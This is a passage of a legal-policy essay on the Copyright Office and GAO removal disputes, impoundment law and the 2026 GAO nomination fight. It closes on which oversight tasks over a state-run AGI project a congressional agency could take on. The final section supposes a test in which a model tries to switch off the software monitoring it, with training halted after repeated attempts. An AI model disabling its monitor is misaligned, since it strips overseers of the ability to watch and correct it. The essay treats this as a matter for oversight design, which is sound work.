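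On 10 September 2025 the D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one, ordered officials to let Perlmutter work while the case continued. In a separate opinion described in Roll Call's *Appeals court halts firing of Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter*, Judge Florence Pan, joined by Judge Michelle Childs, reasoned that Perlmutter worked for Congress, so the President had no authority to remove her, least of all over the advice in the AI report. Pan called the removal "akin to the President trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk". She also gave a narrower reason based on the federal vacancies law, which lets a President fill certain empty posts temporarily. Blanche had taken over under that law, but Pan read it as covering executive agencies and not the Library, so Blanche was probably not the Librarian and Perkins was probably not the Register.

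Judge Justin Walker dissented. He thought Perlmutter exercised executive power by overseeing copyright law, and compared her to Gwynne Wilcox, a National Labor Relations Board member whose dismissal the Supreme Court had allowed to stand while her lawsuit went on. Walker wrote that the justices had "recently, repeatedly, and unequivocally" suspended orders that kept such officers in their jobs.

The administration asked the justices to suspend this order too. They waited until they had decided *Slaughter* and the Federal Reserve case, then refused in two sentences on 30 June 2026. They added that the refusal was "not a ruling on the merits of the legal issues presented", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*. The justices had repeatedly allowed the President's dismissals to take effect over the previous year, so the refusal suggests that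 at least some of them saw this case as different. But they may have been persuaded only by the point about the vacancies law, which has nothing to do with the separation of powers. In *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*, the law professor Reid (2026) guesses that the Court preferred to wait, hoping that a new Librarian or a new statute would end the dispute.

The district judge in Perlmutter's case asked for new arguments at the start of July. On 1 September she asked the D.C. Circuit to reverse his 2025 ruling against her, as Moreno (2026) reported in *Copyright Chief Says Cook Ruling Bolsters Firing Challenge*, for the legal news service Law360. She relied on the Supreme Court's decision protecting Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. According to Lidgett (2026), in *2 House Democrats Say Trump Can't Fire Copyright Chief*, two senior House Democrats supported her, arguing that only the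 Librarian could dismiss a Register.

On 21 September the district judge paused the main case because Congress was considering a bill to let the President appoint the Register, and he thought the bill could have an "obvious effect" on the dispute (Moreno (2026), *Copyright Chief Firing Fight Paused Over Pending Legislation*). The House had passed the bill in June (Roll Call (2026), *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power*). The appeal continued, and on 1 October the administration told the D.C. Circuit that Cook's victory did not entitle Perlmutter to stay in office (Lidgett (2026), *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

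A ruling in a different case in November gave Perlmutter some help. Congress had provided that the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, could be removed only with the approval of an advisory board. The administration tried to remove the director, Michael Abramowitz, without that approval, after the President had dismissed six of the board's seven members and left their seats empty. In *Abramowitz v. Lake* the D.C. Circuit unanimously ruled for the director. It reasoned that the President still had enough control because he could remove the board members and appoint others, according to RedState's *You're Fired! Not So Fast, Says DC Circuit in Voice of America* (2026), an account on a conservative news site. If a President must go through the board to remove the director, he presumably must go through the Librarian to remove the Register. The ruling covers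 an executive agency, so Perlmutter could rely on it even if her own office were executive.

### Whether the Copyright Office executes the law

The argument that the Copyright Office exercises executive power begins with its duties. Every three years it reviews requests for exemptions from the ban on breaking digital locks, such as the software that stops people from copying a film, and then issues rules that bind the public. The Copyright Claims Board, a tribunal inside the office, decides small disputes between copyright owners and people accused of copying their work. Reid thinks *Slaughter* points towards treating both functions as executive, since Roberts named rulemaking and in-house adjudication. He finds less in the opinion about registering copyrights or advising other agencies. But a clerk who refuses to register a work applies a statute to a private person, and most American authors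 need a registration, or a formal refusal, before they can sue.

In 2012 the D.C. Circuit considered whether the Librarian could appoint the judges who set copyright royalty rates. The Constitution lets Congress give such appointments to the head of a department, and the court ruled that the Librarian was one and that in this role the Library was part of the executive branch. There is also a practical objection to looking only at where an office sits. If being inside an agency of Congress were enough to protect an official from removal by the President, Congress could have saved Slaughter's job by moving the FTC into the Library.

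On the other side, Pan emphasised that the Register is Congress's chief adviser on copyright. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that has often criticised the office, also describes the office's main responsibilities as administrative and advisory, in an article on Techdirt's *copyright office* page. Defenders of the office can add that anyone facing a claim before the Copyright Claims Board may opt out, so the Board's decisions bind only people who agreed to take part or failed to object. They can also note that Congress has kept copyright registration in the Library since 1870 and that *Slaughter* left room for functions that have traditionally stayed outside the executive branch.

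Reid is sceptical of the historical argument. Congress has long protected the Federal Reserve's governors by statute, but it never restricted the President's control of the Librarian. Earlier Presidents left the Librarian and the Register alone out of political restraint, so the tradition Perlmutter would rely on did not come from a legal duty. He thinks a mixed agency might still escape the rule in *Slaughter*, but is not confident that it would.

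The argument from duties seems stronger for the digital-lock rules and the tribunal, and the argument from advice seems stronger for a report like the one on AI training. Pan and Walker could both be partly right, because the same official does all of this work. If a court ruled that the Register belongs entirely to Congress, Perlmutter might keep her job but lose some of its powers, because under *Bowsher* an agent of Congress could not make binding rules. Reid reports that Roberts, Sotomayor and the government's lawyer discussed this trade-off when the Court heard *Slaughter*. Sotomayor presented it as a choice between striking the executive functions and striking the President's power to dismiss.

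Perlmutter doesn't need to win that argument to keep her job for now, because the point about the vacancies law is enough. Even if she won on every point, a Librarian confirmed by the Senate could lawfully dismiss her on the first day in office.

### Could a President dismiss a Comptroller General?

A President who had dismissed the Librarian might think that he could dismiss the Comptroller General too, since he appoints both. The rules for the three offices differ in important ways:

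| | Librarian of Congress | Register of Copyrights | Comptroller General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The President, with Senate consent | The Librarian | The President, with Senate consent |
| Term | 10 years, renewable | None | 15 years, once |
| Statutory rule on removal | None | None | Impeachment, or a joint resolution for a listed cause |
| Duties most like execution | Issues the exemptions for digital locks | Registers works and recommends exemptions | Settles accounts, reviews bid protests, may sue over withheld money |

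Hayden's dismissal is therefore a poor precedent for removing the Comptroller General. By default, the appointer may remove an officer only where Congress has not provided otherwise, and Congress has had a separate rule for the Comptroller General since 1921. Under section 703, the President's only part in a removal is to sign or veto the joint resolution. Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026) cites budget analyst Bobby Kogan as saying that Democrats could remove a new Comptroller General in 2029, despite the fifteen-year term, if they controlled both houses and the presidency. They would still have to find one of the causes listed in the statute or amend it.

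A President who wanted to dismiss a Comptroller General without Congress would have to argue that section 703 is unconstitutional. He could start with the powers the GAO still has. The Comptroller General may sue to make the administration release money that Congress has appropriated, and *Slaughter* placed the discretionary power to sue at the core of executive authority. The Comptroller General's settlement of an official's accounts is also conclusive on the executive branch by statute, and a protest to the GAO can delay a contract. Roberts wrote that the Court had long since abandoned the idea of powers that are only partly executive. On that reasoning, an officer who holds any executive power holds some of the President's power and must answer to him for it. If the Court followed its recent practice and struck the removal clause, the President could dismiss the Comptroller General at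 will under the default rule.

Russell Vought, the director of OMB, used language that fits this argument when he called the GAO "a quasi-legislative independent entity" and said it should not exist, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*, a report on a Senate hearing in November 2026. "Quasi-legislative" was Sutherland's word for the FTC, and Roberts ridiculed it. Applying it to the GAO suggests that the agency belongs with the regulators that have just lost their protection from removal, although Vought does not claim in that report that the President may dismiss the GAO's head.

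The Comptroller General's best answer is *Bowsher*, where the Court decided that he is subservient to Congress. The Court examined only his power to set the budget cuts, found it executive, and took it away, leaving both the officer and the removal clause in place. Burger reasoned that without the clause the Comptroller General might become subservient to the executive branch, and that concern applies directly to this dispute. *Slaughter* did not disturb any of this. Its rule covers people within the President's "general administrative control", and for most of the GAO's history nobody in the government has treated it as part of his administration. If one of the GAO's remaining powers is executive, a court should therefore strike that power and leave the Comptroller General's tenure alone.

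The executive branch's own position also makes the President's argument harder. For decades the Justice Department has treated the GAO's legal opinions as advice, and in March 2026 OMB reminded agencies that the GAO's views did not bind them. If that is correct, most of the GAO's decisions do not execute the law, and the President has little executive power to reclaim. Government lawyers could argue both positions in the alternative, but they would have to explain why the President must control an official whose conclusions his departments are free to ignore.

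I think the Comptroller General would have the better case under current law, although *Bowsher* may give less protection than it first appears to.

Burger chose to strike the budget power partly because the 1985 Act had a fallback in case that power was struck down, and Congress has written no such fallback for bid protests or the settlement of accounts. In 1986 retirees sued because the Comptroller General's power had cost them money, so the judges looked at the power. A dismissed Comptroller General would instead rely on the removal clause while the President attacked it, and might have to ask the court to strike some of the GAO's own powers to get the job back. Congress could reduce the danger in advance by repealing the powers that look most executive, which the GAO does not need for its audits.

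A President who won that case, or who acted before any court ruled, would still have trouble installing a replacement. The President used the vacancies law to name an acting head at the Library, but that law excludes the GAO by name. Under section 703, an officer whom the Comptroller General had already designated would take over until the Senate confirmed a successor. The President would have even less basis for dismissing that officer, because he would not have appointed her and so the default rule would give him no power to remove her.

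It is also uncertain whether a court could reinstate a dismissed Comptroller General. In *Slaughter* the administration argued that courts cannot reinstate an officer even when the dismissal is unlawful. Sotomayor rejected the argument, and the majority did not need to rule on it because it upheld the dismissal. The D.C. Circuit has since kept Abramowitz in his job by injunction, and the Supreme Court has left Perlmutter in hers while the litigation continues. A Comptroller General would probably ask for the same treatment, and would have a stronger statute to rely on than either.

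## Impoundment, the vacancy and the nomination fight at the GAO, 2025–2026

*Bowsher* left undecided whether the Comptroller General may sue an administration for withholding money that Congress has appropriated. By December 2026 the GAO had found that the Trump administration had illegally withheld money about a dozen times, and the Supreme Court had suggested that few others could sue over it. The Comptroller General's post had been vacant for most of a year, and whoever filled it would decide whether to sue.

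### The Impoundment Control Act

In the early 1970s President Richard Nixon refused to spend billions of dollars that Congress had provided for sewage treatment, housing and other programmes. Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which allows two kinds of impoundment. A deferral delays spending within the fiscal year. The President may order one only for a few reasons, such as saving money through greater efficiency, and not because he disagrees with the programme. A rescission cancels the money permanently, and only Congress can do this, by passing a bill.

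Suppose a President wants to cancel $100 million for flood defences. The procedure goes like this:

1. The President sends Congress a message proposing the cancellation, and may withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers it.
2. The Comptroller General reviews the proposal and reports to Congress. If the President withholds money without sending a message, the Comptroller General can report it instead, with the same legal effect.
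3. If Congress does not pass a bill cancelling the money within the 45 days, the President must release it.
4. If he still withholds it, the Comptroller General may file a statement with both houses explaining the case, wait 25 days, and then sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge can order any official to make the money available.

Both waiting periods exclude days when either house has adjourned for more than three days. The Act allows but doesn't require the Comptroller General to sue, so one who prefers not to can let a violation pass.

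The original Act also let either house veto a deferral by its own vote. *Chadha* made that veto invalid, and in 1987 the D.C. Circuit struck down the whole deferral power, reasoning that Congress would not have granted it without the veto. Congress enacted a narrower deferral power in the same 1987 law that repaired Gramm-Rudman-Hollings, and left the Comptroller General's power to sue unchanged.

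Only one Comptroller General has sued to force the release of withheld money. In 1975 President Gerald Ford's administration was holding back about $264 million meant to subsidise mortgages for lower-income home buyers. Ford had reported this as a deferral, but the authority to commit the money was due to expire that August, so Comptroller General Elmer Staats told Congress that the delay amounted to a cancellation. Congress did not pass a bill to cancel the money, and in April Staats sued James Lynn, the director of OMB. The administration released the money later that year, so *Staats v. Lynn* ended before any judge had decided whether the Constitution allowed the suit.

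### The findings since 2025

The GAO had identified 12 violations of the Act by the President's budget office, according to a Federal News Network count reported in IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026). The early ones, in 2025, concerned electric vehicle charging stations, grants to museums and libraries, the Head Start preschool programme and medical research grants. The GAO was still looking into about two dozen matters late in 2026, including whether the administration had illegally withheld aid to Ukraine, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury*.

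The hardest legal question concerns the "pocket rescission", in which a President proposes a cancellation so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress's 45 days to consider it run out. If he sends the message about the flood defences on 1 June, the 45 days end in mid-July at the earliest, and the department still has about eleven weeks to commit the money. If he sends it on 29 August, they end on 13 October, after the money has lapsed on 30 September.

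The administration argues that the Act lets a President withhold money for 45 days and sets no deadline for sending the message. The GAO replies that the Act leaves cancellation to Congress. If Congress does nothing, the money is released in an ordinary rescission but expires in a pocket rescission. The GAO's reading fits the Act's purpose better, though Congress could have prevented the argument by including a deadline.

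President Trump used a pocket rescission in August 2025 to cancel $4.9 billion, most of it foreign aid. In 2026 he used another to cancel about $810 million. About $567 million of that was for organisations serving refugees, asylum seekers and other noncitizens, according to RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026). The GAO called the second rescission illegal in September 2026. Vought replied on X that the GAO had become "hyper partisan" and that its legal views depended on whether a Democrat was in the White House.

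Vought's charge of bias has some support. In 2020 the GAO found that the first Trump administration had broken the Act by delaying military aid to Ukraine, and in 2021 it cleared President Biden's pause on building the border wall, on the grounds that the delay arose from how the programme worked. But in 2014 the GAO found that the Obama administration had broken spending law by moving five prisoners out of Guantánamo without giving Congress the notice required by statute. A few decisions cannot prove or disprove bias, since one President may have withheld more money than another. The wall decision is the best evidence for Vought's charge, and reasonable budget lawyers disagreed about it.

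The administration also rejects the findings because, it argues, the GAO belongs to the legislative branch and has no authority over the executive (Krawzak 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, Roll Call). That is largely right about the GAO's legal opinions, but it doesn't rule out a lawsuit by the GAO, since a judge, not the GAO, would give the order.

### Who can sue

Organisations that had been promised the money sued first. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that aid groups could not bring most of their claims over frozen foreign aid, then revised its opinion, leaving room for a narrower suit. A district judge ordered the administration to commit the money. On 26 September, four days before the funds were due to expire, the Supreme Court suspended his order for about $4 billion of them. The majority wrote that the government had shown well enough, for that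 early stage, that the Impoundment Control Act ruled out the groups' suit. Justice Kagan, joined in dissent by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, objected to the Court taking up so important a question on a hurried application.

In the order, the justices gave a preliminary view on whether the Act excludes lawsuits other than the GAO's, which is a different question from whether a plaintiff has suffered an injury. Politicians and journalists usually go further and summarise the order as saying that only the GAO has standing to sue. Their summary is still a fair inference, because the Act gives an express right to sue only to the Comptroller General. The inference is weaker, though, because one of the Act's opening clauses says that the Act does not affect the claims of any party to litigation over an impoundment.

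The GAO had not sued by the time of Ueland's nomination, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump’s nominee for comptroller general?*, which retells a Politico report. Members of both parties wanted it to sue. They were most concerned about money for education and health research, which The New Republic's *Trump Is Sneaking One of His Cronies Into a Critical Post* put at more than $1 billion.

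The Act makes a suit over a pocket rescission difficult. If the President sends his message on 29 August and the Comptroller General files the required statement the same day, the 25-day wait before suing ends on 23 September at the earliest, which leaves a week to sue before the money lapses. Courts can keep money available after its expiry date if someone sues in time, but a long enough break by either house would push the wait past the end of the fiscal year. The Comptroller General would also face the standing problem from *Walker v. Cheney* and would risk a ruling that ended the power to sue. Those are reasons for caution, but OMB probably worries very little about a power that nobody has used in court since 1975.

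### Whether the suit would execute the law

The argument against the suit starts from *Buckley* and *Slaughter*, which both treated suing to enforce the law as executing it. *Bowsher* bars an officer whom Congress can remove from doing that work. The Comptroller General would choose which of the 12 violations to pursue, interpret the Act and the spending law involved, and ask a court to order a department to spend money. This goes further than the suit over Cheney's records, which would have produced only information.

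Defenders of the power reply that the Comptroller General would be protecting Congress's control of public money and would not be suing any private person. The 1985 deficit law required the President to follow the Comptroller General's figures, whereas under the Impoundment Control Act a judge decides who is right. Congress may also have its own right to sue. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit let the House sue over money that Trump had moved to the border wall, although the Supreme Court vacated that ruling once the dispute was over. If a house of Congress can sue to defend its appropriations, it can plausibly send an agent to do so.

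The difficulty with this reply is that, under *Chadha* and *Bowsher*, Congress's part ends once a law has passed. An appropriation is a law, and making a department comply with it looks much like executing it. The defence is therefore stronger when the Comptroller General sues at the request of both houses than when he picks a case himself. Such a request would also answer Judge Bates's complaint in 2002 that Congress had not backed Walker. The current Act requires only that Congress be notified.

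The objection is awkward for the administration. Its lawyers persuaded the justices in 2025 that the Act's procedures leave no room for suits by aid groups, and the only lawsuit those procedures provide for is the Comptroller General's. If that lawsuit is unconstitutional, nobody could enforce the Act in court, and the case for keeping the aid groups out would be much weaker. A judge might well prefer to let the Comptroller General sue rather than reconsider whether aid groups can. No court has had to choose, and none will unless a Comptroller General sues.

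### DOGE and the budget

Gene Dodaro remained Comptroller General in 2025 while the administration replaced or dismissed the heads of many other oversight offices. In May, within days of the dismissals at the Library of Congress, DOGE asked to assign a team to the GAO. The GAO declined, saying that a legislative-branch agency is not subject to executive orders. By then, DOGE teams were working inside many executive departments, which could not refuse on that ground.

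In June 2025 Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee made the next attempt to weaken the GAO. They proposed cutting its funding by almost half, from about $812 million to about $415 million. Salaries make up most of the agency's costs, so the cut would have forced out a large part of its staff of about 3,000. Their bill would also have stopped the GAO from spending money on an impoundment lawsuit without Congress's approval. The Senate did not agree, and the spending law that ended that autumn's government shutdown kept the GAO's funding roughly level.

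Vought has cited the attempted cuts as evidence that Congress also considers the GAO partisan. The GAO's defenders point to its savings, which the agency estimated at $62.5 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to RedState. Dodaro's tenure would not have stopped the cuts.

### Eleven months without a Comptroller General

Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown took over as acting head the next day. Dodaro had published findings against the administration for months, but President Trump never dismissed him. Trump had dismissed the Librarian of Congress by email. Nobody outside the White House knows whether he considered dismissing Dodaro too, but he could avoid a court case he might lose by waiting a few months for the term to expire.

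Republicans held six of the ten seats on the congressional commission that had to recommend a successor. Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's Homeland Security committee, told Politico that it would be a mistake to choose someone "real active in political processes" (Morley 2025, *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head*, Newsmax). Senators Gary Peters, the Homeland Security committee's senior Democrat, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, said the commission never met in 2026.

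In November Democrats won control of both houses for the Congress that begins in January 2027. According to aides cited in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026), Paul's staff asked some Democratic offices for names of candidates on Wednesday 11 November and gave them until 8 a.m. the next day. By Friday the White House had already sent ethics paperwork to the GAO on one candidate, Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy for management at OMB. President Trump nominated him on Monday 16 November.

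Ueland had spent much of his career as a Republican aide in the Senate, where he was chief of staff to Majority Leader Bill Frist and later ran the Budget Committee's Republican staff. He also lobbied for several years and was the White House's director of legislative affairs in Trump's first term. The GAO is investigating the closing of the US Agency for International Development, the foreign aid agency, which he oversaw at OMB.

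### Whether the President and the commission broke the law

David Walker, a former Comptroller General, called the process "illegal, irresponsible, and not in the interest of the nominee" in a Marketplace interview, *Here's why you should care who leads the Government Accountability Office* (2026). Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supported Ueland, thought the White House seemed to have followed the letter of the law but wasn't sure it had followed the spirit.

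The text of section 703 supports parts of both views. It requires the commission to recommend at least three people, but does not specify when the commission must meet, who calls the meeting or how many members must agree. It does not require the parties to agree. It also does not forbid the President to nominate somebody the commission has not recommended, and such a ban would probably be unconstitutional.

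The six Republican members sent the White House three names, according to Roll Call's reporting as relayed by RedState: Ueland; Brian DeBusk, a medical equipment executive; and Roland Foster, a longtime congressional aide. Six is a majority of the ten members, and a majority of a public body can ordinarily act for the whole, but it normally does so at a meeting to which every member has been invited. The commission held no such meeting. An overnight email poll, taken when the President's choice was apparently settled, is hard to describe as a recommendation by the commission. Paul told reporters that the White House had asked him to advance Ueland's name, which suggests that the White House chose Ueland before the members sent their list.

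Paul correctly said in his defense that each party had sent its own list during the last vacancy. In a Fortune article written with the economist Steve Hanke, Dodaro and Walker claimed that the law requires the commission to "jointly develop and transmit" a list and that the process had worked this way since 1980. But the word "jointly" is not in section 703, and neither man came from a joint list. In 1981 the commission did meet and vote for eight names, including Bowsher's. After Bowsher left in 1996, the members could not agree, so each party sent President Clinton its own list, and he chose Walker, who was on both. In 2010 the parties again sent separate lists to President Obama.

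Paul left out the work that came before those lists. In both cases the commission had formed, sought applicants and interviewed candidates together, about 20 of them before Dodaro's appointment by Krawzak's count. The Senate then confirmed all three nominees without serious opposition. Paul's other complaint, that Democrats had known about the vacancy "for months and months", is partly fair. The statute did not stop a Democratic member from proposing a meeting, but the four Democrats could not have outvoted the six Republicans.

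Even if the commission broke the law, a court might never rule that it did. Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, told reporters that his side was not "at the lawsuit point" and wanted the Senate to vote against Ueland. If the Senate confirmed Ueland, a challenger would need an injury caused by something he did as Comptroller General, which would be hard to show because most of what the GAO produces is advice. A judge might also reason that the President could nominate Ueland and the Senate could confirm him regardless of what the commission had failed to do.

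### The hearing

Paul's committee questioned Ueland on 19 November, along with about a dozen other nominees. Ueland said he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody" and would "call it as I see it". He argued that his time at OMB would be useful to the GAO because his office there works with every department on its financial controls. He graded the GAO's performance "medium", citing 30 unresolved items on its list of programmes at high risk of waste or failure. He also rejected Vought's view that the GAO should not exist. According to FedScoop, he said he had told Vought he wanted the job and "that was the extent of the conversation".

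When Senator Peters pressed him on impoundment, Ueland replied that he had not read the GAO's findings against his own office because he did not want to prejudge them. In later written answers he called himself "not conversant" with the legal questions and suggested that Congress or the courts should clarify them. He promised to resist interference and to ask the GAO's lawyers when he should recuse himself from a case.

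A judge nominated to a higher court would similarly refuse to discuss a pending case. The answer is stranger from a deputy director of OMB, who had a professional reason to read 12 findings that his office had broken the law. He did give a view on at least one question, telling senators that the law on pocket rescissions was unclear, which is roughly the administration's position. Recusal would be awkward too, because a Comptroller General who stood aside from every dispute involving OMB, the aid agency and the layoffs of 2025 would miss much of the GAO's most important work, and somebody would still have to decide whether to sue.

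Ueland's supporters could have made more of the office's history. Krawzak called it unprecedented to nominate a top OMB official for the job, and Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, asked reporters to look up the last time a political appointee from such a partisan agency got it. The nearest case is Elmer Staats, who was deputy director of the Bureau of the Budget, as OMB was then called, when President Johnson chose him in 1966. In 1975, as Comptroller General, Staats sued the head of his old office. The first Comptroller General, John McCarl, came from the staff of the Republican congressional campaign committee.

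These cases show that a fifteen-year term can free an appointee from old loyalties, but they do not fit Ueland very well. Both earlier appointments predate the commission. Staats was a career budget official who had worked under Presidents of both parties, and he did not inherit open investigations into decisions he had helped to make. John Roth, a former inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, compared Ueland to a football coach who decides to referee the game he has been coaching.

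In a letter of 30 November opposing the nomination, 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party came to regard the GAO's leadership as partisan, its members could dismiss even well-supported findings, and the career staff's work, though still rigorous, would lose its value to Congress. More than 20 former inspectors general had already written against the nomination, according to *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV.

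When the committee voted, Paul said there was "bipartisan agreement" that the GAO was objective, FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* reported. His statement weakens the obvious answer to the former employees, which is that Vought and many Republicans already distrust the agency and a Republican head might win some of them back. Paul complained that waste and fraud had grown during Dodaro's time, and he blamed Congress for ignoring the GAO's recommendations.

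### The vote and the delay in the Senate

The committee approved Ueland on 1 December by eight votes to seven, along party lines. Senate Republicans had been confirming nominees in large groups, with a simple majority and a short debate, and wanted to finish as many as possible before January. Tillis refused to let them include Ueland in a group (Heckman 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*, Government Executive).

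When the nomination was announced, Tillis said he was "not a fan" of Ueland and complained that OMB had never proved the savings DOGE claimed. By December he was objecting to the process. On 4 December he called it a "tactical nuclear weapon" against the Senate's customs, but described Ueland as a "wonderful human being", according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026), which cites Semafor. Tillis had also worried that Ueland would become the one official able to sue OMB on Congress's behalf. Susan Collins of Maine, another Republican leaving the Senate, raised the same concern about Ueland's link to Vought. Murkowski objected that the Senate was ignoring its own law. John Curtis of Utah had called Ueland a partisan pick for a bipartisan office, but came to support him after receiving assurances about the GAO's independence.

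Republican leaders could still bring the nomination to the floor on its own, but that would take time they wanted for other business. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed Ueland and everyone voted, he could lose three Republicans and still win on the Vice President's tie-breaking vote. According to Talking Points Memo, Ohio's Sherrod Brown was due to take his seat in mid-December, ahead of the other new senators, because the Republican he replaces is filling an unexpired term. After that Ueland could lose only two Republicans, and Tillis, Collins and Murkowski had all criticised the nomination.

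As of 4 December the Senate had not voted. A nomination still pending when a Congress ends goes back to the President, who may send it again. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, who will chair the committee from January, plans to look for someone both parties can support. Until the Senate confirms someone, Brown has the power to sue.

The delay may therefore suit the critics, although an acting head is less secure than a confirmed one. If the Senate did confirm Ueland, the statute that kept Dodaro in office would protect Ueland just as firmly until 2041. Bobby Kogan of the left-leaning Center for American Progress thinks Congress should remove Ueland if the Senate confirms him on party lines, but a party-line confirmation is not one of the statute's listed causes for removal.

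### Two bills on who appoints

The fixed term worked as Congress intended while somebody held the office. The weak point was the vacancy, when the President could choose his own auditor. The law meant to give Congress a say in that choice had no deadline and nobody to enforce it.

H.R. 6028, which the House passed in June 2026, would let Congress choose the Librarian of Congress. It is the bill for which the judge paused Perlmutter's lawsuit. It does not cover the Comptroller General, but another House bill, H.R. 6517, does. If only H.R. 6028 became law, the President would keep the power to nominate the Comptroller General.

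If Congress chose the Comptroller General, the appointee would not be an officer of the United States, and *Buckley* would bar him from suing to enforce the law even more clearly than *Bowsher* does now. Congress might have to give up the impoundment lawsuit to get an auditor whom no President had picked, though the change would not affect audits and reports. To keep the lawsuit, Congress could leave the nomination with the President and change the commission's rules instead, setting a date for its first meeting and requiring a recorded vote. It could also let a Comptroller General stay on after the term ends until the Senate confirms a successor. That would leave no vacancy to exploit, but a President who liked the incumbent could then put off a nomination for years.

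Neither choice would stop a party that controlled the White House and both houses of Congress from installing an ally. The six Republicans on the commission could have met in March 2026, voted for Ueland over the Democrats' objections and still complied with section 703. Congress could prevent that only by requiring some votes from the commission's minority, a rule it could impose on a body that only makes recommendations. H.R. 6028 and H.R. 6517 both lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first, and any replacement that the new Democratic majorities pass will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house.

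## Which tasks over a state-run AGI project could go to an agency of Congress

Whoever heads the GAO, Congress could give it only some of the work of overseeing a state-run AGI project. No court has considered an agency of Congress that oversees the building of AI, so the answers below are inferences from cases about budgets, contracts, elections and airports. A court could disagree with some of these inferences. The same answers would apply to a new body that Congress set up under itself.

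### Sorting the tasks

In general, an agency of Congress may investigate and report what it finds, but it may not make decisions that others have to obey.

| Task | Could an agency of Congress do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the project's money and computing power | Very likely | The GAO already audits federal spending, and nobody has to act on an audit |
| Inspect records and premises | Very likely, if a statute grants access | Congress could demand the same information through a committee |
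| Run its own tests of the models | Likely | A test only informs Congress, as long as no legal consequence follows from the score |
| Take reports from whistleblowers | Very likely | Hearing from employees is part of investigating |
| Give legal opinions | Very likely, if they do not bind | Departments already treat the GAO's opinions as advice |
| Report to Congress, in public or in secret | Very likely | Congress created the GAO partly to inform it |
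| Publish material the President has classified | Contested | Presidents claim control over state secrets |
| Sue for records | Contested | The suit seeks only information, but a judge dismissed the one such suit for lack of standing |
| Sue over unlawful spending | Contested | The suit defends Congress's budget decisions, but it also enforces a law |
| Pause the project during a review | Contested | Courts upheld a pause on contracts under protest but struck down an airport board's power to delay decisions |
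| Sit on the project's board without a vote | Probably not | An appeals court removed Congress's non-voting officers from the Federal Election Commission |
| License or stop training runs | Almost certainly not | The decision would bind the people running the project |
| Approve the release of a model | Almost certainly not | The project could not lawfully act without the agency's consent |
| Set binding safety rules | Almost certainly not | *Slaughter* treats writing such rules as executive |
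| Give orders to project staff | Almost certainly not | Managing federal employees is the executive's job |
| Impose penalties | Almost certainly not | A penalty enforces the law against a particular person |

An agency of Congress could audit computing power in much the same way as money. Suppose the project runs 100,000 specialised chips around the clock, which provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the project's logs account for only 60 million, the auditor would ask what the chips did for the other 12 million. They might have been under repair, or somebody might have used them for an unreported training run. This is close to what the GAO has always done. The 1921 Act required the Comptroller General to tell Congress about every expenditure or contract that broke the law.

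Testing a model is newer work for an auditor, but it is still a form of investigation. An agency could take a copy of a model, measure how often it helps a user make a nerve agent, and report the figure to a committee. But if the agency could take over the project's chips whenever it wanted to run a test, it would be deciding how the executive uses its equipment. Congress could avoid that by fixing the amount of computing time in the statute or by paying for separate machines. The purpose of the tests also matters, as it does for any investigation, so a statute that sent the results to Congress for use in legislation and budgets would be safer than one that sent them to a prosecutor.

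Whistleblowers raise a similar problem. The agency could hear from an engineer who says her managers hid a test result, and it could pass her account to a committee. If the managers fired her, the agency could not order them to rehire her, because that would mean deciding a dispute and binding a department. Congress could instead let her sue.

A GAO legal opinion that a training run broke the project's statute would not be binding, but senators and judges could read it. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Bowsher* that Comptroller General John McCarl disregarded the Attorney General's reading of a pay law in 1923 and wrote that he "may not accept the opinion of any official" as controlling his duty. Departments now disregard the GAO's opinions in much the same way.

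Secret reports are probably as lawful as public ones. The agency could send a classified report to the committees that handle intelligence and a shorter one to everyone else. It could also send a copy to the White House. Justice Stevens noted in 1986 that the Comptroller General already has to give the President information on spending on request, and that an official can owe duties to two branches while belonging to one.

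### Whether it matters that the project is public

In *Slaughter* the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate "against private parties". Supporters of a stronger congressional agency could argue that this leaves room for the agency to give orders to a government project, which is not a private party.

*Bowsher* makes that argument hard to win, because the 1985 cuts fell on federal programmes and Chief Justice Burger was troubled by a command to the President. The project might also involve private parties. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that recommended an AGI programme in 2024, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the government would have to work through "contract vehicles with AI companies". If so, an order to stop training would also stop the companies' paid work.

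Congress could not avoid the rule by setting the project up as a government-owned company and voting its shares. In *Springer v. Philippine Islands* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down laws of the Philippines, then governed by the United States, that let the leaders of the legislature help vote the government's shares in a coal company and a bank. The Court reasoned that choosing the directors was an executive task.

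### A halt after a failed test, in five drafts

Suppose Congress wants the project to stop training any model that tries to escape supervision. The test gives the model 100 tasks in which it has a chance to switch off the software that monitors it. It fails if it does so three times or more. Congress could write the halt in at least five ways:

| Draft | Likely to survive in court? | What could stop the project if the President wanted to continue? |
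|---|---|---|
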